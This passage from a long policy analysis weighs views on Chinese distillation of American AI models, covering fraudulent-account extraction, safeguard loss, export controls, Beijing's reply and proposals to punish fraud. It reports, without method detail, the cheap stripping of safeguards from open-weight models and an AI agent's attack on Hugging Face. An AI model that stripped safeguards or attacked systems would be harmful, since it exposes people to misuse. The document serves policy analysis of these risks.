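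Advocates differ on how strongly they link distillation to the loss of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told the House China committee that safeguards are often lost, which allows wider misuse in fields such as biology and chemistry. Michael Kratsios went further in his April memo. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes him as writing that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Intent is harder to prove than neglect, but the argument doesn't depend on intent, because a student model that never learned to refuse is as dangerous as one whose developer removed the refusals.

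The argument also does not require the student model to equal its teacher, because a model somewhat weaker than the best can still help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as passing on capabilities with "minimal performance loss", but that description fits a firm compressing its own model better than a rival working from purchased text. Kratsios conceded in the same memo, as quoted by Asia Times, that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

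### After the weights are public

Anthropic argues that open release multiplies the risk, because the capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee estimate that someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. They also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source network-probing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

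The users may include third states. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies finding that Russian military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on isolated machines, where no provider could see the requests.

Publishing a model's weights also gives other developers a teacher model they can query without limit. CNAS argues that once one Chinese firm has absorbed the gains from an American model, others can distil from that firm. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls this a "distillation cascade" and acknowledges that sanctions on named firms cannot easily reach it. The later firms don't need to contact an American server, so the original provider has nothing to detect.

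The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as an online companion to an October 2026 report. The companion traces the route from the resellers through the American API and the student model to later users, including Chinese state bodies. SCSP finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. It cautions that the route illustrates a mechanism and that it has not followed the whole chain for every model.

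The Chinese military's use of open-weight models is better documented than the intermediate steps by which American capabilities reach it. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. Some institutions linked to the Chinese military have also collected the outputs of American models directly, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications described in SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

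SCSP also charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. By its readings, the gap was approximately 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and 9 in November 2025. Later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 would make it 5. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that convergence does not establish its cause. The timing is another reason for caution, since most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, while the largest campaigns that Anthropic has dated took place in 2026. The gap then widened during 2025, when, according to the American agencies, DeepSeek and Moonshot were both distilling. It might have widened more without distillation, but benchmark scores are not enough to establish whether it would have.

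### The link to chip controls

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that estimated the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from the American share without importing chips. When Claude writes out a solution, the computation runs on the provider's hardware, as did the far larger computation needed to train Claude, and the distiller pays only for the answer. CNAS adds that this frees Chinese developers' own scarce chips for other work.

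Advocates argue that many observers have drawn the wrong lesson from Chinese models. Anthropic says the models' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and that people who cannot see this distillation wrongly conclude that good engineering can defeat export controls. Some drew that conclusion from R1's reported cost. *2028* calls the controls "incredibly successful". It credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, but says they have stayed close by gaining access to American models and to restricted chips, either smuggled or in data centres abroad. If Anthropic is right, a strong Chinese model is evidence that the controls are poorly enforced, not that the policy is bad.

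This reading can accommodate almost any result. If Chinese laboratories fall behind, the controls are working, and if they keep up, somebody must be evading them. A fair test would require knowing how much of their progress came from the outputs of American models, which CNAS accepts that outsiders cannot measure directly. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter essay responding to *2028*, likens Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic does cite executives at Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint. Their complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt these laboratories, but not of how far distillation offsets the controls.

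Advocates also say that large-scale distillation needs chips. Anthropic writes in *2028* of a "minimum threshold of compute" below which a laboratory cannot distil effectively. Sending the queries takes the distiller very little computing power, but training the new model and serving it to customers take a great deal.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and would spend 30 of them generating and checking its own training data (the figures are invented). If it collects the data from an American model instead, it can use all 100 for training. If export controls then cut its supply to 50, the collected data is still useful, but the laboratory has half as much computing power to train on it. This is why *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, presents action against distillation as a way to get the most out of export controls. The Reuters review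 carried by AsiaOne supports this argument, concluding that distillation could weaken the chip controls but cannot remove the need for advanced computing power.

The threshold is probably much lower for transferring a single skill than for building a model that competes with Fable 5 on all tasks. As described earlier, the Shanghai researchers fine-tuned an existing Qwen model on only 10,750 examples. If a dataset of that size were enough to transfer a weapons-relevant skill, chip controls would do little to prevent it. They offer more protection against the development of a new general-purpose frontier model.

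### What the view asks of states

An originating state would have to treat its firms' outputs as part of what it controls. It would expect the firms to verify customers, look for coordinated accounts and share what they find with each other and with the government. American policy has moved partly in this direction. Kratsios's memo committed the administration to sharing information about distillers with companies and developing best practices with them. In June a presidential memo told the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to help companies protect advanced models against theft and copying, according to GovExec (2026). Anthropic wants the government to close the gaps in chip controls, including remote access to data centres abroad. American export law does not cover that access because it applies to the sale of chips, not their remote use.

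CNAS extends the demands to places that host the resellers, mainly Hong Kong and Singapore. It wants American diplomats to press them to enforce their own laws against fraud and unauthorised access, and to offer technical help. From China, advocates want an end to the campaigns. Just Security proposes rising penalties that the United States would ease in return for verifiable commitments to stop distilling and to dismantle the networks of fraudulent accounts. (The legal measures come up in a later section.)

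These last conditions cover how a Chinese firm gets its training data, not what it publishes. A firm could meet them and still release a model with dangerous skills if it developed those skills itself. If the worry is that anyone can download help with a weapon, the releasing state would also have to restrict the publication of such models, regardless of where their training data came from.

### The weakest premise

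The weakest step in the argument is the one from training on ordinary answers to gaining dangerous skills. A distiller cannot train on dangerous answers if the provider's safeguards block them, and if the safeguards fail, a malicious customer can get those answers directly, without training a model. Distillation therefore adds to the danger mainly indirectly, when training on harmless answers makes the student model more capable in general, including at dangerous tasks.

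The skills that distillers reportedly collected, as listed in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, include legal work, creative writing, mathematics and software engineering, and none of them concerns weapons. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. Training on coding probably also makes a student model better at cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing software. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Representative Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of a House bill against distillation, defending the bill on the ground that American models have "transformative cyber capabilities". It is much less obvious that training on coding would make a student model better at biological weapons.

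The House committees' most alarming example is good evidence that a dangerous skill can reach open-weight models quickly, but it too leaves unclear whether distillation was the cause. The committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and restricted it to selected partners, so Zhipu would have had difficulty collecting its outputs in bulk. Zhipu's model may have gained the skill from the outputs of weaker American models, from Zhipu's own training, or from both.

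### The firms' interest and their reply

The companies that make this argument stand to gain if governments accept it. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation behind the September advisory. Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, explained that the American companies considered the activity a breach of contract because its purpose was to train competing models. The House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models for their low price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. A measure that drove those models out would therefore help the sellers of closed ones. Anthropic's *2028* also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which would presumably include Claude.

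Anthropic answers that the threat extends beyond any one company or region. It also says that it keeps Claude off the Chinese market for national security reasons, a policy that presumably costs it sales. Just Security replies that the American government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, whatever the companies did to obtain their own training data.

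Some people who share the concern, including tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), want American companies to slow down to leave more time for safety work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the two ask whether Chinese developers would catch up in the meantime. They single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a good deal to Chinese capabilities and looks easier to fix than other sources of American help.

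The companies' commercial motive doesn't make their claims false, but it matters because they still supply most of the evidence. Just Security conceded in spring 2026 that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted laboratories, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. The agencies' September advisory did little to change that.

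## The case that distillation is ordinary practice

Anthropic and the American agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate way to train models. China's Ministry of Commerce, several Chinese scholars and some American investors argue that Washington therefore has no good reason to treat distillation by Chinese firms as an attack. They have different motives. The ministry is defending Chinese companies against sanctions, the scholars object to American companies and agencies setting rules for everyone else, and the investors mostly want American start-ups to have the same freedom to distil.

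### Beijing's position

China's first official reply came on 24 April, the day after the White House memorandum. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the accusations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to a report in the state-run *Global Times*, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, the day after the American security agencies published their advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry calling distillation "essentially a neutral technical means" that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry said the technique makes better use of human knowledge and helps countries develop their AI industries. It accused the United States of trying to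 preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. It offered talks between the two governments, and promised countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms on the pretext of distillation.

The ministry defended the technique but said little about access, although false accounts and resellers make up most of the American case. The longer Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), comes closest to addressing access when it objects to broad regional limits in some American companies' user agreements. The ministry calls these *bawang tiaokuan*, roughly "overlord clauses", meaning unfair terms that a powerful seller imposes on customers. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic keeps Claude off the Chinese market and a Chinese laboratory therefore cannot buy access openly, even for uses that Anthropic allows elsewhere.

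But neither a company's refusal to sell nor the fact that everyone distils justifies using its service through accounts opened under false names. A defender of the ministry can reply that breach of contract is a private matter, and that the provider can close the account or sue without the National Security Agency's help. The ministry makes a similar point when it accuses Washington of using security agencies to interfere in normal commerce. In Senate testimony, Toner described the American companies' own complaint as one about breach of contract, which supports this reply. The reply is weaker where a distiller invents identities, because that can also be fraud, which states prosecute.

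### American firms that distil

In July the Commerce Ministry had countered that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry did not name any, but others have documented several cases.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Interconnects reports that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can see this because Nvidia, unusually, publishes the data it uses in the later stages of training.

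A third case is Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor launched in March 2026. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from Fudan University's AI governance centre, reports that developers found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl" in Composer 2's API responses. Cursor's co-founder then admitted that the company had built the model on Kimi K2.5. A colleague said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2.

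The Fudan essay and Interconnects also give examples of American developers who trained on the outputs of closed models:

| American model | Developer | What the developer used | Were the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Outputs of Chinese models | Yes |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Outputs of Kimi K2.5 | Yes |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | The weights of Kimi K2.5 | Yes |
| Olmo | Ai2, a research institute | Outputs of several models | Some |
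| Alpaca | Stanford | Outputs of OpenAI's GPT models | No |
| Vicuna | Berkeley | Outputs of OpenAI's GPT models | No |
| Not named | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Outputs of OpenAI's models | No |

The first three cases show that American developers depend on Chinese models, but they are poor evidence of a double standard. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi's weights further, which is not distillation. Nvidia and Thinking Machines did distil, but from models that Chinese firms had published for others to use. According to Sequoia, a Western laboratory has a legal path to learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT or Claude.

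The last four cases are closer to what the Chinese firms allegedly did, and xAI's is the closest because xAI competes with OpenAI commercially. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had ever distilled technology from OpenAI, Musk first answered that AI companies generally distil. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls distilling from closed APIs a longstanding grey area. The American and Chinese cases have been treated differently. xAI's came up in a civil trial between two American parties, while the Chinese cases led to a joint advisory from three security agencies, and the advisory lists xAI's Grok among the victims. However, the accounts of the American cases do not mention false identities or anything like the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

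The Commerce Ministry has also claimed support from American industry. In the Chinese text of its July statement, Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026), it said that some large American multinationals had described distillation as a widely used technique. It may have meant an open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies signed, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories call distillation widely used and warn policymakers against confusing it with misappropriation. They also say that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and ask for targeted remedies, so OpenAI's signature is consistent with its accusation against DeepSeek.

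### Training on other people's work

American laboratories trained their models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it without asking the writers. American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, which is known as fair use. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington cannot call the American laboratories' training fair use and then call Chinese training on the outputs of American models a "malicious attack".

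This argument is easy to make against Anthropic. The Fudan essay cites a lawsuit in which authors accused the company of downloading about 7 million pirated books to train its models, and which it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in September 2025. When Anthropic published its first figures on distillation in February 2026, Musk replied, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

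The comparison only partly supports distillers. In June 2025, before the settlement, a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but it let the claims about acquiring and storing pirated copies go ahead. If the same distinction between training and acquisition applied to distillation, training on a model's outputs could be acceptable even though opening false accounts to collect them was not. An American company that defends its own training as fair use would find it awkward to argue that training on outputs is unacceptable, and a Chinese company would find it awkward to defend the false accounts.

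### Who gains when distillation counts as an attack

Chinese scholars emphasize the American companies' finances more than the ministry does. According to the Fudan essay, a single training run for a frontier model costs billions of dollars or more. If a competitor can get similar capabilities cheaply by distillation, the return on that investment falls, so the companies ask the government to protect it. On this account, calling the issue "national security" turns a commercial worry into a reason for state action. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications similarly accuses Washington of habitually conflating commercial competition with national security to justify further sanctions.

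Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, told the *Global Times* in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", that is, to deny latecomers a method that helped the leaders rise. (Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of distillation three months later.) Yet Tian also called for global rules that distinguish legitimate innovation from "malicious infringement", thereby conceding that some conduct deserves a penalty.

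The companies have an interest in the outcome, but so does anyone who funds expensive research. If rivals could copy every new model cheaply, investors might stop paying for new ones, and there would be no new models to distil.

The Fudan essay also argues that distillation cannot replace independent innovation. It credits Chinese laboratories with their own advances in model architecture and efficiency, and says the American account greatly overestimates what distillation contributes. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about investment. If Chinese firms gain little from American outputs, they would lose little by giving them up, and American companies would have little to fear. The two arguments are compatible only if distillation makes particular skills cheaper to develop without supplying most of a model's ability, or if the American companies are mistaken about the threat.

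### An American distillation regime

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a startup investor that signed the July letter. When asked in September what regulators should do about distillation, he said "I would do nothing", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He suggested "an American distillation regime" under which smaller American labs could train open-weight models on the outputs of Claude or GPT.

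Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers may do with the answers they have bought, and that access to models trained on broadly public data should be more like a public good. Tan's worst fear is that a single company with the best researchers and the most capital will leave everyone else behind. To prevent this, Tan wants strong open-weight models alongside closed models whose makers can still charge enough to stay in business, a balance Tan calls a "tightrope". These reasons have little to do with defending China. Tan does not defend the use of stolen credentials and wants American laboratories to get access legitimately.

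The technology analyst Ben Thompson has proposed a law to the same end, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post also titled *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* The law would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, and would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. AI companies would be protected from copyright suits and in return would have to let others learn from their models. Thompson also considers distillation nearly impossible to stop, since it consists of ordinary requests to an API.

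Sequoia prefers a licensing system that would let verified American and allied companies buy the right to train on a frontier model's outputs, with metering and audits, and possibly only after a delay. Providers could withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities, and the United States would keep making distillation harder for Chinese firms. Sequoia's motive is competition with China. It complains that American start-ups now get American capabilities through Chinese models because they can't train on American models' outputs directly.

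These last two aims conflict. Sequoia would allow licensed companies to publish the resulting models, which Chinese developers could then use as teachers. A delay would preserve some of the American lead, but only for as long as the delay lasts.

### Cheaper models and outside inspection

Supporters of open models also point to their users. Sequoia cites figures showing that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compares using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Businesses can use open models for routine coding, summaries and customer service.

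The savings may be smaller than the listed prices suggest. Thompson (2026) notes in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's Sol, but reportedly uses significantly more tokens. If Kimi uses twice as many tokens as Sol for a task, the output costs the same.

Researchers also benefit, because they can alter an open-weight model and examine its internal workings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Outside inspection could also help enforce a ban on weapons assistance, because any government can download an open-weight model and test it for dangerous skills without asking the developer. A government needs the company's cooperation to test a closed model early, and Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times*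 report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

Inspection has limits, however. Sequoia points out that the weights do not reveal what data a model was trained on, and that testers may miss a behaviour that only an unknown trigger activates. If testers first see a model on the day of its release, anything dangerous they find is already public. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge the risks of release but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

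### What this view asks of states

Neither the ministry nor the American investors discuss a weapons-assistance ban directly, but their position extends to one. A Chinese developer that asks Claude programming questions and trains a model on the answers has used a commercial service. It may have broken Anthropic's terms, but it hasn't helped anyone build a weapon. The originating state has also complied, provided that its firms refuse dangerous requests from every customer. If the student model later gives weapons assistance, the releasing state is responsible, because its firm chose to publish the weights.

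This division of responsibility is practical because nobody has to prove where a model's training data came from. It also explains the claim that breach of contract is a private matter. A ban on weapons assistance should apply to any developer that publishes a dangerous model, even one that paid for its data honestly. If a developer lied to Anthropic to get its data, Anthropic can sue, even if the resulting model is harmless.

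The position would be demanding for China, however. Beijing could not blame an American teacher model for a dangerous skill in a Chinese release, and would have to make its firms test their models before publishing them. The Fudan essay objects to "unilaterally defined" security red lines, but that would not apply to a ban both governments had accepted. If the United States adopted Tan's or Thompson's proposal, American firms would publish more models distilled from American ones, and Washington would likewise have to answer for them as the releasing state.

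## The case for punishing fraud rather than distillation

Some American analysts want to punish Chinese laboratories for using false accounts, but not for training on the outputs. The most complete proposal is *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies Chinese technology at the American Enterprise Institute and once advised the State Department, would have Washington sanction laboratories for "industrial-scale fraud" but not for distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) defends a similar position on legal grounds. Nathan Lambert had already asked in Interconnects that people call the Chinese conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because the phrase "distillation attack" stigmatizes a technique that almost every developer uses.

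The argument is that a government can punish organised deception to gain access, whereas nobody can enforce a ban on distillation. Even a perfect ban, on this view, would achieve less than its supporters hope, because distillation explains only part of Chinese progress.

### Why a ban would fail

A ban would have to control what customers do with text they have already bought. A company that uses Claude to write software will usually keep its requests and the answers, and those files are already most of a training set. Fedasiuk's point is that any legitimate customer can rearrange outputs into training data. (Fedasiuk links this claim to Sokhansanj's essay, but Sokhansanj argues that broad restrictions would aim at the wrong target, not that nobody could enforce them.)

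It is also hard to say which models a ban would cover. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to write a first batch of examples and trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text. The small model then processes many documents, and the developer trains another model on the result, often from scratch. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT and leaves the question open, but a court applying the ban would have to answer it. Providers have also rarely enforced their own terms against the practice. Before the Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts.

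A government could enforce a ban on distillation at least against developers who publish their training data, as Nvidia does, or who admit the practice in court, as Elon Musk did. The ban would therefore burden developers who are open about what they do the most. Lambert expects Chinese firms to keep distilling despite a ban, much as Chinese makers of image and video models already use copyrighted material that American companies consider too risky.

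Providers' one reliable defence is to stop selling general access. In an earlier Interconnects essay, Lambert suggested that a laboratory could offer its best models only inside its own products, but doubted that any leading laboratory would give up its API. Uren thinks the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 out of service in June probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they prevented practically everyone from using the model.

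### A partial cause

The second step concerns how much the outputs contribute. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and regards Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as the firm's own. He concludes that stopping the campaigns would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, similarly considers distillation a good way to start a model reasoning but far from the main driver. The American agencies' September advisory contradicts this step outright, since it calls distillation the core of the firms' development. (A later section weighs the evidence.)

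If the agencies are right, cutting off access would hurt Chinese laboratories far more than Fedasiuk expects, and tougher measures would be easier to justify. The third step would still hold, because using a false identity is just as deceptive when the answers are very useful.

### Where the line falls

Fedasiuk lists three marks of fraud: invented identities, infrastructure built to evade detection, and systematic circumvention of security controls. A laboratory that trains on the open internet, or distils a model whose developer published the weights, is competing fairly. A customer who merely breaks the user agreement has usually committed a civil wrong, for which the provider can sue.

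American computer-crime law draws a similar line, as Sokhansanj explains. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a law about access, so someone who is allowed to enter a system generally doesn't violate the Act by having an improper purpose. But in *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. A laboratory that opens an account under its own name and trains on the answers has probably only broken its contract. If the provider closes the account and the laboratory returns under a false name, it may have committed a crime, even if it asks the same questions.

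Others use broader tests. IAPS defines a distillation attack by the intent to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms, without the corresponding investment. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* objects to companies that obtain proprietary capabilities "without authorization". Either test could cover a customer who lied to no one, and the IAPS test might well cover xAI.

Fedasiuk weakens his distinction and makes his position less coherent by saying that the theft of trade secrets should trigger sanctions. He accepts that a single answer is not a secret, but argues that the behaviour encoded across millions of conversations is. If so, an honest customer who collected enough answers would also hold the secret, and the offence would depend on how much text was collected as well as on the deception. Sokhansanj doubts that such a claim would succeed under current law and fears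 that it would give AI companies a new property right in text they did not write.

Punishing fraud also requires establishing that it took place. Fedasiuk wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US government's AI testing body) or a similar independent office to develop the ability to verify attacks, because sanctions based on the accuser's own analysis raise due process questions. The agencies' advisory a month later did not provide that independent verification.

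He also expects more of the companies. He says hobbyists on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. He argues that a company that wants the government to treat its outputs as strategic assets should first secure them, with customer checks and monitoring that make bulk collection expensive. Just Security replies that companies' own defences have not changed the incentives and will not deter Chinese laboratories. Both can be right, since security measures and legal penalties are usually used together.

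### What controls can buy

If a ban would fail and fraud penalties only slow Chinese developers down, a dangerous skill that exists in a closed model will eventually exist in an open one. This reasoning comes from Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which separates two kinds of policy target. A government may want to restrict whichever models are currently the most advanced. These need enormous computing clusters, so there are few to watch. Or it may want to restrict a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The first developer to reach that level pays a great deal, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly.

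Some invented figures show what a control achieves in the second case. Suppose the first model with the skill costs $90 million to train and the cost falls to a third each year. A developer with $10 million can afford it after two years. If a crackdown on false accounts doubles the cost of catching up, the extra delay in years is

delay = ln k / ln r

where k is the factor by which the control raises the cost and r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. With k = 2 and r = 3, that comes to about 0.63 years, or seven and a half months. The delay is worth having, but it ends, and the next developer needs less money still. To keep the skill scarce, the government would have to tighten its controls every year on a growing number of developers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to take an interest in anyone with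 a large enough plot of land.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made the general case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They point out that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend adaptation alongside such limits, meaning measures that reduce the harm expected once a capability has spread to a given degree.

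Toner calls the period between the first model with a skill and the point when that skill is widely available an "adaptation buffer". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, applies the same idea to hacking. It puts the gap at four to seven months and describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Punishing fraud is one way to lengthen the buffer, which Toner supports as long as nobody mistakes it for a permanent barrier.

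### What preparation would involve

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests warning and training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' skills into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. Fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, only 75 vulnerabilities had patches by an update of 22 May, and several maintainers of shared software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough. A state that wants to use its few months well should therefore pay for people to check reports, write patches and install them, rather than for another bug-finding tool, which would mostly add to the backlog.

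Defenders also need models that will help them. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models, its staff turned to a commercial frontier model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. They then used a Chinese open model, which CEPA's *Cybersecurity* says defused the danger. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, consider the incident one of the best arguments against banning Chinese models in the United States, since attackers elsewhere would still have them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers gained a near-frontier open model just as Washington restricted defenders' access to frontier models. Commercial providers could offer an alternative to Chinese models by verifying defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them.

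Biological preparation takes longer. Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. Screening is attractive because someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen must still get the DNA, and the supplier can refuse the order whichever model they used. Toner, who disclaims expertise in either field, thought in 2025 that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun. A government can organise screening fairly quickly, but new vaccines usually take years, so a delay of months does much less for vaccine development.

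Toner accepts that the buffer could prove too short. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, is less willing to rely on it in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025). He noted that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within four months of o1's preview. He wants a legal duty to test powerful models, perhaps with a minimum testing period, and agreements between the major powers on which abilities AI may have.

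Fedasiuk's own programme would do little to help with this kind of preparation. He would require companies to disclose which base model their services run on, and fund American open-weight models to compete with Qwen and Kimi. Disclosure would help customers worried about hidden flaws in a Chinese model. More good American open-weight models would give attackers more models to choose from.

### The honest customer

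The obvious objection is that a student model can be dangerous even if nobody lied to make it. Suppose a company in a country where Anthropic sells Claude opens an account under its real name, pays full price, asks many questions about chemistry and programming, trains a model on the answers and publishes the weights. The company has broken its contract if the model competes with Claude, but it hasn't deceived anyone about who it is. If the model can help with a weapon, it is just as dangerous as one trained on answers collected through 25,000 false accounts.

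Developers can also benefit from distillation without committing fraud themselves. Sequoia Capital points out that a Western laboratory can lawfully train on a Chinese open-weight model that allegedly drew on Western ones, and punishing the Chinese firm does not remove its model from circulation. Uren reports that some resellers sell logs of their customers' requests and answers to Chinese model makers. The customer may be a student or a hobbyist with no interest in distillation, and the model maker that buys the log never accesses an American server.

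Defenders of the fraud test argue persuasively that large campaigns tend to become fraudulent even if they begin honestly. A provider that knows a customer's identity can monitor its traffic, limit it or close the account, and a customer that wants millions more answers then has to hide. Fedasiuk would treat resellers like firms that tranship restricted chips and put them on the trade blacklist. He concedes that a determined laboratory could still disguise its requests by routing them through third countries, but says these channels would be slower, more expensive and smaller.

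Punishing fraud works best against the copying of a model's general ability. It works less well against the copying of a single skill, which might need only thousands of examples, few enough for an honest customer to buy before anyone noticed. The only available response to that is the previous section's rule that the releasing state has models tested before publication, wherever their data came from. Sokhansanj would first have the government find out whether distillation improves dangerous skills or strips safeguards, and whether existing open models already give the same help. That is sensible, though it would use up some of the time the controls are meant to provide.

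An originating state that adopted this view would prosecute deception and help its firms secure their services, but would not be responsible for everything an honest customer learned from those services. It could do both without knowing whether a weapons-relevant skill had already left the country.

### Whether punishment would deter anyone

The fraud test still needs penalties that deter. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter carried by Lawfare, found the promises in the White House's April memo reasonable but feeble. He compared its plans for information sharing, coordination and best practices with the measures that had failed to stop twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He thinks Chinese laboratories want the technology too much to give up. He regretted that the memo left out chip controls, which he considers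 the most effective American tool, and cited the delay of DeepSeek's V4 model after the firm tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips.

By July he was more pessimistic, because distillation had turned out to be a small part of a much larger grey market. Professors, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for access to American models. Suppliers forge identity documents for them, and where a provider demands a live check, agents travel to poor countries to recruit people to complete it. Access sells for as much as 70 to 90 percent below official prices, partly because resellers exploit free sign-up credits and sell the logs. At those discounts, enforcement would have to raise grey-market prices three to ten times to match official ones.

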